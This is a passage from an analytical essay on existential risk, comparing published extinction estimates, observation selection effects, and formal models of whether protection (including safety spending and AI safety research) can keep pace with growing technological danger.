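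The 2008 survey and Ord's 2020 book give almost the same estimate of the danger, twelve years apart. If the danger had doubled every ten years, as in the worked example of exponential growth, an estimate of 19 percent in 2008 should have risen to about 38 percent by 2020. These expert estimates therefore don't show an exponential rise, but they are only weak evidence against rapid growth, because they come from different people and cover slightly different outcomes.

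In 2022, 169 people spent months making forecasts and exchanging arguments in a tournament held by the Forecasting Research Institute. About half were experts, and the rest were "superforecasters", people with a strong record of predicting world events. The median expert gave a 6 percent chance of human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 1 percent. The superforecasters' record may not make their estimate more reliable, because Beard and colleagues report that such people become much less accurate when they forecast more than a year ahead.

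In July 2019, the median forecast on the website Metaculus gave a 1 percent chance of human extinction by 2100. The mean was 8 percent because a few people gave very high numbers, so the choice of average matters a great deal. The forecasters also had little to gain from being right, since nobody could collect winnings after extinction. The site therefore asks people to answer in good faith.

ÓhÉigeartaigh cites a survey of 2,778 published AI researchers by Grace and colleagues. Depending on the question's wording, between 38 and 51 percent of respondents gave at least a 10 percent chance to advanced AI causing human extinction or something equally bad. This shows how widespread the worry is among researchers, but AI is only one source of danger, and AI researchers aren't necessarily good at forecasting extinction.

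Some published estimates of extinction risk rely on the *doomsday argument*, which uses no evidence about particular dangers and treats people alive today as a random sample from human history. The astrophysicist Richard Gott reasoned that there is a 95 percent chance that the present falls within the middle 95 percent of that history, in which case humanity's future will last between 1/39 and 39 times as long as its past. If that past is 200,000 years, there is a 2.5 percent chance that humanity ends within about 5,100 years. Beard and colleagues cite another version that gives a 20 percent chance within the next century, which is about 400 times Gott's figure for the same century if his risk is spread evenly over the 5,100 years. Bostrom argues that some of the conditions needed to apply the doomsday argument to humanity don't hold.

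Beard and colleagues reviewed dozens of such estimates and found that 45 percent of their sources, including every source on AI, relied at least partly on someone's opinion, without direct reference to a model, data or a formal argument. Relying on opinion seems hard to avoid for dangers without precedent, but estimates made this way are not measurements.

The estimates are easier to compare as yearly risks. Converting them assumes that the risk is constant over each period, which may well be false. *Quantifying the probability of existential catastrophe* (Baum, 2020) argues that the probability also depends on how severe a catastrophe must be to count.

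| Estimate | Event | Period | Constant yearly risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kennedy: one in three to even | War between the US and the USSR | One crisis | Not comparable |
| Bostrom: at least 25% | Any existential disaster | No limit | Can't be calculated |
| Rees: at least 50% | End of present civilisation | 2003 to 2100 | At least 0.71% |
| 2008 survey: 19% | Human extinction | By 2100 | 0.23% |
| Ord: one in six | Existential catastrophe | 100 years | 0.18% |
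| Experts in 2022: 6% | Human extinction | By 2100 | 0.08% |
| Superforecasters in 2022: 1% | Human extinction | By 2100 | 0.013% |

### From the natural background to one in six

The best argument for a large rise compares these figures with an upper limit on the natural risk of extinction. In 2019, Snyder-Beattie and colleagues put that limit at one in 870,000 a year, based on how long the genus *Homo* has survived. At a constant risk of that size, the genus would have had only about a 10 percent chance of lasting two million years, and at a much higher risk its survival would be very surprising.

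Ord's figure is equivalent to 0.18 percent a year, about 1,600 times the natural estimate. The true ratio could be larger, since the natural estimate is an upper limit. It could also be much smaller, because the superforecasters' 1 percent gives a ratio of only about 110. Ord's figure also includes catastrophes short of extinction. ÓhÉigeartaigh cites Seth Baum's warning that a natural disaster might be more dangerous to modern civilisation, with its fragile systems, than to early humans.

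Even a ratio of 110 would be a very large increase, and this comparison is much stronger evidence than the 2009 figures that technology has made the world more dangerous. But it doesn't show how the risk rose. If the yearly risk was at the natural limit in 1945 and had reached 0.18 percent by 2020, it could have jumped once in 1945, risen steadily or risen exponentially.

| Yearly risk | Single jump | Linear | Exponential |
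|---|---|---|---|
| 1980 | 0.18% | 0.09% | 0.004% |
| 2020 | 0.18% | 0.18% | 0.18% |
| 2045 | 0.18% | 0.24% | 2.1% |
| 2070 | 0.18% | 0.30% | 25% |

The exponential curve doubles about every seven years. If it continued, the chance of a catastrophe since 2020 would reach one half by about 2057, compared with about 2195 for the straight line and 2400 for the single jump. A third data point could help rule out some of these shapes, but only if it measured the same kind of event.

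Ord's estimate is also an average for the coming century, not a figure for 2020. It is incompatible with this exponential curve, which would make catastrophe almost certain by 2120. The danger could still be growing exponentially, but only more slowly or from a lower starting level.

### What survival can prove

The record since 1945 can't settle the question either. The chance of getting from 1945 to 2020 without a catastrophe was 87 percent on the curve with a single jump, 93 percent on the straight line and 98 percent on the exponential. Humanity would probably have survived in every case, so its survival is only weak evidence for one curve over another.

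A more fundamental problem with using survival as evidence is that only survivors can consider it, whatever the risk was. Suppose the yearly risk since 1945 is initially equally likely to have been 1 percent or 0.01 percent. The chance of surviving the 81 years to 2026 is 44 percent at the higher risk and 99 percent at the lower. By the usual rules of probability, survival should cut the chance of the higher risk from 50 percent to 31 percent. But if the calculation should allow for the fact that only survivors can make it, survival doesn't favor either risk and the chance stays at 50 percent.

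This is an *observation selection effect*, in which the evidence people can have depends on their being alive to observe it. Bostrom applies it to natural disasters. Even if life on most Earth-like planets dies out before intelligence evolves, intelligent beings will live on a planet where life survived, and will see a long record of survival. He adds that this holds only if there are enough Earth-like planets for life to survive that long on some of them.

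Philosophers disagree about how far to take this argument. John Leslie imagined a prisoner who survives a firing squad because every marksman misses. It would be more sensible for the prisoner to suspect that they missed on purpose than to say only that he would not otherwise be there to wonder about it. Similarly, humanity's survival may be some evidence of safety even though nobody can observe extinction. Bostrom himself wrote in 2002 that the field needed more foundational work before anyone could be confident about such reasoning.

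The objection seems weaker for dangers since 1945 than for those in the two million years behind the natural estimate. Somebody born in 1940, before nuclear weapons existed, could have predicted a high or low chance of living to old age, and would probably have died if the danger had been very high. But nobody alive today would have been born if an asteroid had wiped out early humans.

If the natural risk is higher than that record suggests, the gap between it and Ord's figure is smaller. People can check this by studying craters and the extinction of other mammals, whose species typically last around a million years. ÓhÉigeartaigh counts five mass extinctions in the last 500 million years, or one every 100 million years on average. That rate is hard to reconcile with a natural risk thousands of times above the estimate.

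Beard and colleagues also note that Max Tegmark and Bostrom allowed for the effect when they estimated the risk of a physics disaster that would destroy the planet. If such disasters were common, most observers would live on planets where life appeared early, before a disaster could strike. Earth formed fairly late for a planet of its kind, which suggests that the disasters are rare. This argument applies to natural disasters but not to ones that only a new kind of experiment could cause.

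The selection effect is also much weaker for catastrophes that leave many survivors. If a nuclear war in 1962 had killed 100 million people, the other 97 percent of humanity would have survived to record it. The absence of such a war is therefore evidence about the chance of nuclear war, though limited because there have been only a few serious crises. It is weaker evidence about the chance of a war that kills everyone.

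Beard and colleagues recommend studying near misses for the same reason. In one of their examples, an asteroid of a certain size has a 0.4 percent chance of hitting Earth each year. There is a 67 percent chance of seeing no impact in a century, so the record of impacts alone would probably make the risk look too low. Counting asteroids that pass close by would give a better estimate. Researchers have used nuclear near misses in a similar way, but people can hide these, unlike craters. The American officials who managed the Cuban missile crisis learned how close the missiles might have come to being used only decades after they were removed.

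## Can protection keep pace with danger?

*An Existential Risk Singularity?* defines the singularity by comparing the rate at which new dangers appear with people's capacity to understand and control them. Torres doesn't say how much risk the unmanaged dangers would add, or how soon. A simple model of the backlog gives an idea of both, though the model isn't from the literature and its numbers are invented for illustration.

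### A backlog of unmanaged dangers

Suppose that two dangers arrive per decade and people manage one. Each unmanaged danger has a 0.01 percent chance per year of destroying humanity, and a managed one has no chance. If there is no backlog at the start, ten dangers are unmanaged after a century, and their combined chance of destroying humanity is 0.1 percent a year. The cumulative chance that humanity has been destroyed reaches 50 percent after about 370 years.

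By the 2009 definition, this world is past its singularity from the start, because dangers arrive twice as fast as people can manage them. Yet the chance of catastrophe in the first century is only about 5 percent. The risk is much higher if the gap between the two rates widens. If arrivals double every twenty years and people still manage one danger per decade, the chance of catastrophe reaches 50 percent after about 113 years, when around 270 dangers are unmanaged.

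Suppose instead that people manage two dangers per decade, as many as arrive, but each remedy comes thirty years after the danger arises. Six dangers are then unmanaged at any time, which makes the hazard rate 0.06 percent a year. The chance of catastrophe reaches 50 percent after about 1,155 years.

| New dangers | Management | Years until even odds |
|---|---|---|
| 2 per decade | 1 per decade | 370 |
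| 2 per decade, doubling every 20 years | 1 per decade | 113 |
| 2 per decade, doubling every 20 years | 1 per decade, doubling every 20 years | 129 |
| 2 per decade, doubling every 20 years | Every danger, after 30 years | 121 |
| 2 per decade | Every danger, after 30 years | 1,155 |

Doubling management capacity every twenty years gains only 16 years, because half of a rapidly growing number of dangers still grows rapidly. Managing every danger thirty years after it arrives is hardly better, because the number that arrive within any thirty years keeps doubling.

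When new dangers arrive at a steady rate, the hazard rate is the product of three numbers: how many dangers arrive per year, how long each takes to be brought under control, and the yearly risk each poses until then. If protection only keeps pace with danger, this product stays constant, and catastrophe is eventually certain. Permanent survival is possible only if at least one of the three numbers falls toward zero fast enough to keep the cumulative hazard finite.

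If the wait halved every fifty years, for example, the chance of permanent survival would be roughly 95 percent. But the wait would have to shrink to one year after 250 years and to about eleven days after 500. Waits that short are hard to imagine for anything that requires a law or a factory. If the wait never fell below a year, catastrophe would again be certain eventually, though it would take over 30,000 years for the chance of catastrophe to reach 50 percent.

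The model is too optimistic in one respect, because it assumes that managed dangers stay managed. If two new dangers arrived per decade, people would be managing nearly a hundred after 500 years. If each had a 1 percent chance per year of escaping control, for instance because a treaty lapsed or an inspectorate lost its funding, old dangers would return about five times as often as new ones arrived.

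### A race between growth rates

Nobody can count dangers reliably, so it may be more useful to treat danger and protection as quantities that each grow at a steady rate. The hazard rate is then danger divided by protection. Suppose it starts at 0.1 percent a year.

If protection grows faster than danger by one percentage point a year, the hazard shrinks by about 1 percent a year. Cumulative risk then never exceeds 0.1, so the chance of permanent survival is about 90 percent. If the two grow equally fast, the chance of catastrophe reaches 50 percent after 693 years. If protection lags by one point a year, the chance reaches 50 percent after about 207 years.

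Only the gap between the two rates affects these results. They are the same whether danger grows at 1 percent a year and protection at 2 percent, or danger at 20 percent and protection at 21 percent. Kurzweil's evidence that technology is accelerating therefore can't show whether danger or protection is growing faster, because protection depends on technology too.

The gap would also be very hard to detect. A lag of one point a year since 1945 would have raised the hazard about 2.2-fold by now, and published estimates of extinction risk differ by much more than that. Yet even a small gap matters in the long run. If protection led by only a tenth of a point, cumulative risk would reach 1, compared with 0.1 for a one-point lead, and the chance of permanent survival would be 37 percent. Humanity could still survive an early lag. If protection lagged by one point for a century and led by one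 point ever after, the chance of permanent survival would be 64 percent.

#### When protection wins too slowly

Danger and protection could also grow as powers of time rather than by a steady percentage. In an example from Trammell and Aschenbrenner, danger grows as (1 + t)^k and protection as (1 + t)², and permanent survival is possible only if k is below 1. They use it to show how faster technological progress could backfire if safety measures didn't speed up with it.

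The threshold is k = 1, even though danger and protection grow equally fast at k = 2. When k is between 1 and 2, protection keeps outgrowing danger and the hazard falls toward zero, but so slowly that cumulative risk still grows without limit.

The original example starts with a hazard of 1 per year, which would make catastrophe likely almost immediately. The same formula gives quite different results with a starting hazard of 0.1 percent a year.

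| k | Chance of permanent survival | Years until even odds |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 99.8% | Never |
| 1 | 0 | About 10^301 |
| 1.5 | 0 | 120,800 |
| 2 | 0 | 693 |
| 2.5 | 0 | 102 |

When k is 1, survival is impossible in the long run, but the chance of survival would take vastly longer than the current age of the universe to fall to 50%. For people concerned about the next thousand years, whether k is above or below 2 matters much more.

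In a more worrying case, danger grows exponentially and protection grows only as a power of time. Suppose that danger grows at 2 percent a year, protection grows as (1 + t)², and the hazard again starts at 0.1 percent a year. The hazard falls for about a century, to less than one in a million a year. It then rises, because exponential growth eventually overtakes any power of time, and the chance of catastrophe reaches 50 percent after roughly 790 years. Several generations of falling risk therefore wouldn't prove that the risk would stay low.

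### What sets the speed of protection?

The political scientist Thomas Homer-Dixon called this shortfall an "ingenuity gap" in his 2000 book *The Ingenuity Gap*. As societies become more complex and change faster, they need more good ideas to solve their problems, and the supply may not keep up. The ideas he means can be technical, such as a vaccine, or social, such as a way to get countries to share it. Social ideas are often scarcer because powerful groups may resist them and they are difficult to test.

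Nielsen (2024), in *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?*, thinks markets supply safety well when a danger immediately and visibly harms the customer. For example, three of the first commercial jet airliners, de Havilland Comets, crashed within a year. Sales of the Comet never recovered, and rival manufacturers studied the crashes and built safer planes.

Markets are much worse at preventing harm that is slow, hard to see or spread across everyone. Nielsen's examples include asbestos, leaded fuel and carbon dioxide. Many car companies long opposed seat belt laws, even though the people at risk were their own customers.

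Refrigerators have posed both kinds of danger. Early models used ammonia, which sometimes leaked and killed people. Manufacturers replaced it with chemicals called CFCs, which solved that visible problem but caused an invisible one, damage to the ozone layer. Governments eventually agreed to replace CFCs under the Montreal Protocol. It helped that DuPont, the largest CFC manufacturer, had begun looking for substitutes more than a decade earlier and stood to profit from the switch.

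CFCs came into use around 1930, chemists published the first warning about the ozone layer in 1974, and governments signed the Montreal Protocol in 1987. In the backlog model, the two main parts of the wait were therefore the roughly 44 years it took to notice the danger and the 13 it took to agree on a response. The phase-out took longer still. Earlier research into the atmosphere would have shortened the wait much more than faster negotiations.

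Nielsen is fairly hopeful about the record as a whole. Over the past four centuries, individuals have gained much more power to do harm, yet violence has declined. He credits this to better institutions and norms, and observes that people respond better when they expect a threat to be severe. This is good evidence that protection does not always lag behind danger. But people made much of this progress by learning from disasters, as they did with the Comet. Nobody would be left to learn from extinction, so protection against it has to rely on foresight, near misses and smaller accidents. Nielsen thinks existing institutions would struggle with artificial superintelligence (AI far more capable than people at almost all intellectual work), partly because people disagree so much about whether it is dangerous.

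#### The lag of law

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) uses the term "pacing problem" for the tendency of digital technology to develop faster than the laws and norms that govern it. This happens partly because many political institutions run on fixed schedules. Parliaments don't meet more often when engineers become more productive, and an international treaty usually needs approval from many national governments.

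Lawmakers also have to choose between acting early and waiting until they understand a technology better. In a passage that Nielsen quotes, von Neumann warned that most first guesses about the changes technology will bring are wrong, so a law passed before a technology exists may ban the wrong thing. But if lawmakers wait, an industry may already depend on the dangerous product. Either way, it helps to train inspectors and decide who has the authority to act, which governments can do before they know exactly what the danger will be.

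### Attack and defence

Some dangers come from people who are trying to cause harm, and these people can adapt to defenses. New technology often helps both attackers and defenders, so whether protection keeps pace depends on which side gains more.

In a 2019 article, Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe examined how the balance between attack and defence changes as both sides invest more. They modelled ground invasions and cyberattacks, and found that in both cases extra investment helps the attacker at first and the defender later. A small army can't guard a long border, so a small invading force can find a gap. Once both armies are large enough, the defenders can cover the whole border.

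The same pattern appears in a simple software example. Suppose a program has 100 flaws, and attackers and defenders each independently find the same percentage of them. An attack succeeds if the attackers find at least one flaw that the defenders missed.

| Share of flaws each side finds | Chance that an attack is possible |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 9.5% |
| 1% | 63% |
| 50% | Almost 100% |
| 99% | 63% |
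| 99.9% | 9.5% |

In the top half of the table, attacks become more successful with every improvement in the tools. This trend would reverse if the tools became good enough, but people who had seen only the top half might conclude that technology always favours attackers. They would also have to survive the most dangerous period, which lies in the middle, to benefit from the reversal.

The result depends on the number of flaws being limited. If programmers keep adding new ones, defenders never finish, and the backlog returns. It is also unclear how well the pattern applies to biology. A defender can fix a program and send the correction to every computer, but nobody can do the same for the human immune system.

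Some attacks may remain cheaper than the defence against them. MacAskill and Moorhouse say that building a swarm of drones currently costs much less than protecting against one. They calculate that a large aircraft hangar could hold one lethal insect-sized drone for each person on Earth, although nobody has built such a weapon. Nielsen worries about easy-to-follow recipes for mass destruction that no defence could stop. His most extreme example is a cheap way of making a large black hole on Earth, which he considers logically possible but implausible. He finds self-replicating machines that consume the environment more plausible. The only protection against such things would be to prevent anyone from developing them.

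Even a working defence can increase the danger. If one nuclear power developed a fully effective missile shield, it could attack without fear of retaliation. Rivals that saw the shield being built might feel pressure to strike before it was finished. MacAskill and Moorhouse give this as an example of the *security dilemma*, in which steps one state takes for its own safety make others feel less safe. The formula that divides danger by protection leaves this out, because in it more protection always means less risk.

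### Defences that cover many dangers at once

Some defences work against many dangers at once, including dangers nobody has identified. The backlog model does not account for them. It treats protection as separate jobs, one for each danger, which makes keeping up with exponential growth in the number of dangers look hopeless.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner give the example of testing wastewater for signs of a new disease. If testing reduces the risk from one biological experiment by a certain proportion, it reduces the risk from a hundred experiments by the same proportion, at no extra cost. Economists call such a good *nonrival*, because one use doesn't leave less for another. By contrast, every new laboratory needs its own safety equipment.

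MacAskill and Moorhouse recommend several broad defences against engineered diseases, including stocks of protective equipment and far-UVC lamps, which disinfect indoor air with ultraviolet light. Neither requires knowing in advance which germ will appear, so both shorten the wait for protection against new diseases as well as old ones.

Suppose that the number of equally risky dangers doubles every twenty years, starting from a total hazard of 0.1 percent a year. If people introduce a new broad defence every twenty years that halves the risk from every danger, the total hazard stays constant. If they introduce one every fifteen years, it falls fast enough for a 92 percent chance of permanent survival. A steady supply of new defences could therefore be enough to keep people safe, even if the number of dangers grows exponentially.

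This requires each defence to halve the risk that the earlier ones left, which may be optimistic. The first defence probably stops the easiest threats, and the ones that get past it may get past the next one for the same reason. An attacker can also look for a weapon that avoids all the defences. No single defence covers every threat. Wastewater testing, for example, does nothing to prevent a nuclear war. Broad defences probably slow the growth of risk within one field more than they reduce the total risk across all fields.

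### A century of progress in a decade

Artificial intelligence could make both new dangers and protections against them arrive much faster. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that AI able to do the work of human researchers would probably lead to a hundred years of technological progress in less than ten.

They start by estimating that human research effort grows at about 4 percent a year, while the amount of research AI systems could do grows at least 25-fold a year as models become more efficient and companies buy more chips. Total research effort grows slowly while AI contributes little, but once AI does as much research as humans, the total would start growing nearly as fast as AI research.

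They don't assume that progress rises in proportion to effort. New ideas get harder to find, and researchers working at the same time duplicate each other's work. To allow for both, they calculate that a tenfold acceleration would require total research effort to grow about 600-fold over the decade. They then raise the requirement to 10,000-fold to allow for slow experiments and scarce equipment. Even in their conservative scenario, in which the largest training runs stop growing, AI research effort grows about ten million-fold in the decade after it matches human effort. (Elsewhere in the paper they give the lower figure as ten billion-fold, which seems to be a slip, but ten million would still be a thousand times more than they need.)

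To show why the speed would be a problem, they imagine the events of 1925 to 2025 happening ten times faster. The Manhattan Project would begin in October 1926, and the United States would drop the first bomb on Hiroshima three months later. The Cuban Missile Crisis would last 31 hours, and Kennedy would have twenty minutes to decide how to answer a Soviet ultimatum. His brother Robert, who took part in the negotiations, later wrote that if the administration had had only twenty-four hours to decide, it would have taken a much riskier course.

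If everything accelerated equally, including human thought, the same history would happen faster. But MacAskill and Moorhouse expect technology to accelerate much more than people and institutions do. They compare this to a century of normal technological change in which everyone is awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day.

#### Objections

Perhaps the most obvious objection is that research needs more than thought. Drug trials take time because researchers have to see what happens to patients, and particle accelerators have to be physically built. MacAskill and Moorhouse reply that AI could reanalyse existing data, replace some experiments with simulations and design the remaining ones much more efficiently. They also point out that the pace of progress is an average across fields, so rapid progress in mathematics, computing and computational biology could make up for slow progress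 elsewhere.

The point about averages supports the claim about total progress, but the total doesn't show whether protection will keep pace with danger. A century of progress in mathematics, for example, might create few new dangers. The worst combination would be fast progress in designing pathogens and slow progress in testing vaccines. Physical bottlenecks could also slow the dangers, since weapons usually need testing too.

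Institutions may be less rigid than the thought experiment suggests. Regulators authorised the first COVID-19 vaccines within a year of scientists identifying the virus, whereas earlier vaccines had usually taken many years. MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that AI advisers could help people make better decisions, but expect human brains and official timetables to remain limits. People could ease these limits by letting machines make more of the decisions, but they would risk losing control.

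Finally, faster arrivals don't always raise the total risk, even if protection stays slow. Suppose twenty dangers arrive over a century, two per decade, and each takes thirty years to bring under control. If each has a 0.01 percent yearly chance of destroying humanity until then, the total chance of catastrophe is about 6 percent. If all twenty arrive within ten years and each still takes thirty years to control, the total is the same, but the risk is concentrated in forty years instead of spread over about 130. This assumes that people can work on all twenty at once.

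The result changes if people can handle only one danger at a time and need five years for each. If a new danger arrives every five years, people can deal with each before the next appears, and the twenty together carry a 1 percent chance of catastrophe. If all twenty arrive within a decade, the queue takes a century to clear, and the chance rises to about 9 percent. So the argument for alarm is strongest where the same few officials, experts or laboratories have to deal with every new danger. MacAskill and Moorhouse claim that faster progress would bring distinctive problems and that people should prepare for them now, but not that it would be worse overall than the usual pace.

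### How much protection does research buy?

All these calculations depend on how quickly effort turns into safety. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) presents a model in which that rate is unknown. An AI company divides its computing power among serving customers, developing more capable systems and researching safety. Knowledge from safety research accumulates and lowers the hazard of every later system, while the hazard that systems would pose without this knowledge rises as they become more capable.

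In Gan's main scenario, the most advanced system would be about 57 times too dangerous to meet a limit on monthly risk. Safety research would have to halve the hazard almost six times. If all the company's computing power went into safety, each halving would take 2.9 months, so meeting the limit would take at least 17 months. Development would take 18 months at full speed, and the company can delay by up to 12 more, which represents its lead over a rival, so it has 30 months in total. If safety research is less than about 57 percent as productive as the scenario assumes, the company can't meet both the risk limit and the deadline.

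Above that level, doing safety research first makes a large difference. Because computing power quadruples each year in the scenario, a company that spends the first year on safety can then follow its original development path with an eighth of its computing power instead of half. It can use the rest for more safety research or for customers. Gan finds that such a policy could cut the chance of catastrophe from 75 percent to 8 percent, even if safety research were only just productive enough for the policy to keep within both limits. The policy would reduce the value of the company's services over five years by 13 percent.

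The figures are based on the judgements of a forecasting group, the AI Futures Project, not on measurements. Gan points out that nobody has measured how much a given amount of safety research reduces the hazard. If the research reduces it very little, a year's delay would add almost no protection, and people would still face whatever danger came from the systems already in use.

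## Do richer and faster-growing societies become safer?

How much a society spends on safety depends partly on how rich it is. The economists Philip Trammell and Leopold Aschenbrenner use this to make what is probably the strongest formal argument against the existential risk singularity. They accept that technology grows exponentially and that danger grows with it if policy doesn't change. But they argue that growth also makes people more willing to pay for protection, so protection can keep up with the danger.

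Aschenbrenner began the work as a summer project at an Oxford research institute, and the 2019 post *Existential Risk and Economic Growth* introduced the first draft. The model described here is the version Trammell and Aschenbrenner published in December 2024. They revised it a year later, mainly changing their conclusions about speed.

### The price of safety

In the model, A is the level of technology, and also the most that people could consume if they spent nothing on safety. They keep a share x of it and give up the rest, either by paying for things like pandemic detection or by banning profitable but risky processes. Actual consumption is therefore C = Ax, and the hazard rate is

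δ = δ̄A^α x^β

The constant δ̄ sets the scale of the hazard. The exponent α sets how steeply the hazard rises with technology when x stays the same, and β sets how strongly giving up consumption reduces it. If α is 1 and β is 2, doubling technology doubles the hazard, and halving the share of consumption that people keep cuts it to a quarter. Trammell and Aschenbrenner assume that β is above 1, so safety has diminishing returns. When β is 2, giving up the first tenth of possible consumption removes 19 percent of the original hazard, and giving up the last tenth removes only 1 percent.

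To hold the hazard constant as technology improves, x has to fall as A^(−α/β). With the same exponents, if technology improves fourfold, people can consume only half of what it would allow, which is still twice as much as before. In general, consumption changes as A^(1 − α/β), so it rises only if β is larger than α.

If α were 2.5 and β were 2, holding the hazard constant would mean cutting consumption by 16 percent each time technology doubled. Trammell and Aschenbrenner set such cases aside because people could avoid catastrophe only by letting consumption fall to zero, which would itself destroy civilisation.

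### Will people buy enough of it?

People may be able to afford safety and still not buy enough. The model has an imaginary planner who chooses x at every moment, weighing consumption against the risk of losing the future. The planner measures the benefit of consumption as

u(C) = (C^(1−γ) − 1)/(1 − γ)

or as the logarithm of C if γ is 1. Here γ describes how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. If γ is 1, a 1 percent rise in consumption is worth the same to a rich society as to a poor one. If γ is 1.5, that 1 percent loses half its value each time consumption quadruples.

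In the model, permanent survival is possible if and only if γ is greater than 1. The planner gives up consumption for safety until the last 1 percent given up is worth as much as the reduction in risk it brings. When γ is above 1, the benefit of consumption has a ceiling, so the value of the whole future eventually levels off while the value of an extra 1 percent of consumption keeps shrinking. The planner therefore accepts less and less risk. When γ is below 1, the two values grow at the same rate, and the planner has no reason to reduce the hazard below a certain level.

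The table gives the long-run behaviour when α is 1, β is 2, technology grows at 2 percent a year and the planner discounts the future at 2 percent a year.

| γ | Hazard rate in the long run | Permanent survival |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | Settles at 0.3% a year | Impossible |
| 1 | Falls in proportion to 1/t | Impossible |
| 1.5 | Falls by 0.4% of its value each year | Possible |
| 2 | Falls by 0.67% of its value each year | Possible |

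When γ is exactly 1, the hazard does fall toward zero, but too slowly to keep cumulative risk finite.

Even a fairly impatient planner can save the species, because the discount rate affects the odds of survival but not whether survival is possible. With γ at 1.5, halving the discount rate would eventually cut the hazard at any given level of technology by about 43 percent.

Most estimates of γ are above 1, which favours survival. But economists estimate it from individuals' choices about work, saving and money, and nobody has measured how it applies to extinction risk. Growiec and Prettner (2026) use the same kind of function in *The Economics of p(doom)* and call this "uncharted territory".

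### The existential risk Kuznets curve

The economist Simon Kuznets suggested that inequality first rises and then falls as countries develop, and later economists described a similar curve for pollution. In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model, the risk of extinction also rises and then falls. While people are poor, they value extra consumption highly and the future relatively little, so the planner adopts every risky technology as it arrives. Once people are richer, giving up some consumption hurts less and they have more to lose. Trammell and Aschenbrenner write that safety "is a luxury", meaning that people spend a growing share of their resources on it as they get richer.

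Trammell and Aschenbrenner start their main example in 1949, when a nuclear war between superpowers first became possible, and set γ at 1.5. The hazard is about 0.1 percent a year in 2024, peaks around 2049 and then declines. The chance of surviving forever from 2024 onward is about 65 percent. Neither the 0.1 percent nor the peak is a prediction. They took the 0.1 percent from the economist Nicholas Stern and chose the other numbers partly so that the hazard would peak at a convenient point on the graph.

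The decline is slow. With these numbers, the hazard would return to its 2024 level only around 2150.

 

Risk would take nearly 2,900 years to fall to the level that Thorstad calculated for a very long future, about 1.6 in a million per century. A time of perils lasting centuries is much less reassuring than one that ends soon.

The sacrifice is also very large. In the long run, x falls by 1.2 percent a year. Two centuries after the peak, people would consume only about 9 percent of what they could, and would spend or forgo the rest for safety. They would still be about five times as rich as at the peak, because technology would have improved 55-fold.

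Actual spending is far below this. Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite Ord's estimate that the world spent about $100 million specifically on reducing existential risk in 2020, roughly a millionth of world output. They think this figure is much too low because it omits the cost of regulation and of efforts to prevent smaller disasters. They also note that the idea of a human-made existential catastrophe barely existed 300 years ago, so spending has at least risen from nothing. In the example, however, the planner spends nothing until the peak and then starts abruptly. Trammell and Aschenbrenner call this unappealing and explain that a small change to the hazard function would make spending start earlier without changing the long-run outcome.

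### Thorstad's objection

*The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) describes a model from Aschenbrenner's 2020 draft in which inventors choose between ordinary technology and safety technology. In the model, the hazard rises with consumption and falls with the supply of what Growiec and Prettner call "safety goods". As a society gets richer, it shifts inventors toward safety and accepts slower growth.

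Thorstad thinks this is the best argument for the time of perils hypothesis, but he rejects it. *Summary*, a digest of his paper *High Risk, Low Reward*, gives his main reason, which is that the draft treats consumption as the source of danger, while the most worrying risks plausibly come from technology. A society can reduce pollution by consuming less, but people would still know how to engineer a virus.

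Trammell and Aschenbrenner believe that their new model withstands this criticism, and they are right about the narrow point. In its hazard function, danger rises with the level of technology even if consumption stays the same share of what is possible. The share given up can also pay for vaccines or enforcement, so the planner isn't limited to making people consume less.

But the broader objection survives, because the model still assumes that sacrifice is powerful enough. Substituting x = C/A into the hazard function gives

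δ = δ̄A^(α−β) C^β

Under the assumption that β is larger than α, better technology makes the world safer whenever consumption stays constant. Thorstad doubts something close to this. Trammell and Aschenbrenner defend the assumption by arguing that if β is smaller, civilisation is doomed whatever the speed. This is a reasonable defence when the question is whether to speed up or slow down, but it isn't evidence that β is larger, so it can't show that a time of perils is likely to end.

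The exponents also have to stay the same forever, including for technologies nobody has imagined. If one of Bostrom's black balls gave individuals a cheap weapon that no spending could counter, β would be close to zero for that danger, and the hazard would stop falling however rich and cautious people had become. In the model, exponential growth in technology is compatible with survival, which is enough to refute the claim that growth alone guarantees extinction.

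### Many governments instead of one planner

No single planner decides how much the world spends on safety. If one country pays to prevent a global catastrophe, every other country benefits, so each has a reason to let the others pay.

The model can be extended to ten equal countries, with the hazard depending on the average share they keep and each government counting only the benefit to its own citizens. Each government then acts as if the future were worth a tenth as much. With the numbers from the main example, serious spending on safety starts about 80 years later, and the hazard peaks at about 0.9 percent a year instead of 0.18 percent. The chance of permanent survival falls from 65 percent to about 10 percent. The chance stays above zero because each government still gets richer and more cautious over time.

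A country that never becomes cautious is more dangerous than one that eventually does. Suppose one country causes 1 percent of today's hazard and never spends anything on safety, while the rest of the world becomes perfectly safe. The hazard from that country grows by 2 percent a year, and the cumulative chance of catastrophe reaches 50 percent after about 360 years. In the long run, survival requires everyone who has the dangerous technology to spend on safety.

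Rivalry can also give governments more to lose from caution. A government that restricts a military technology gives up consumption, and it may also lose a war if its rivals carry on. Growiec and Prettner argue similarly that no AI company can credibly promise to hold back, and that an agreement within the United States would fail if China and others didn't cooperate. They add that the decision to deploy a dangerous AI may fall to a few political leaders or chief executives with an unusually high tolerance for risk. In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model, a planner with a γ of 0.7 would let the hazard settle at 0.3 percent a year, however rich the world became.

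Trammell and Aschenbrenner acknowledge that they assume good policy, and cite Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley, who argue that governments spend far too little on existential risk even by conventional standards. They reply that bad policy would have to be both severe and lasting to outweigh the benefits of growth. Free-riding between countries on climate change has been both severe and lasting, which weakens their reply.

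### Moving through danger faster

If technology follows a fixed path and each level carries its own yearly risk, the danger from a given level is the hazard there multiplied by the time spent there. Moving twice as fast halves the time and therefore halves the risk. Adding up over all levels gives

H = ∫ δ(A)/Ȧ dA

where Ȧ is the speed at which technology advances. A temporary acceleration lowers H if H is finite. If H is infinite, catastrophe is certain with or without the acceleration, and speed makes no difference to whether it ever happens.

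Speeding up technology can look like a mistake at first, even when it improves the chance of permanent survival. Suppose technology in the main example suddenly jumped ten years ahead in 2024. The yearly risk would immediately rise by 22 percent, because people would reach the more dangerous levels of technology sooner. But they would also skip ten years of exposure to risk, and the chance of permanent survival would rise by about 0.7 percentage points.

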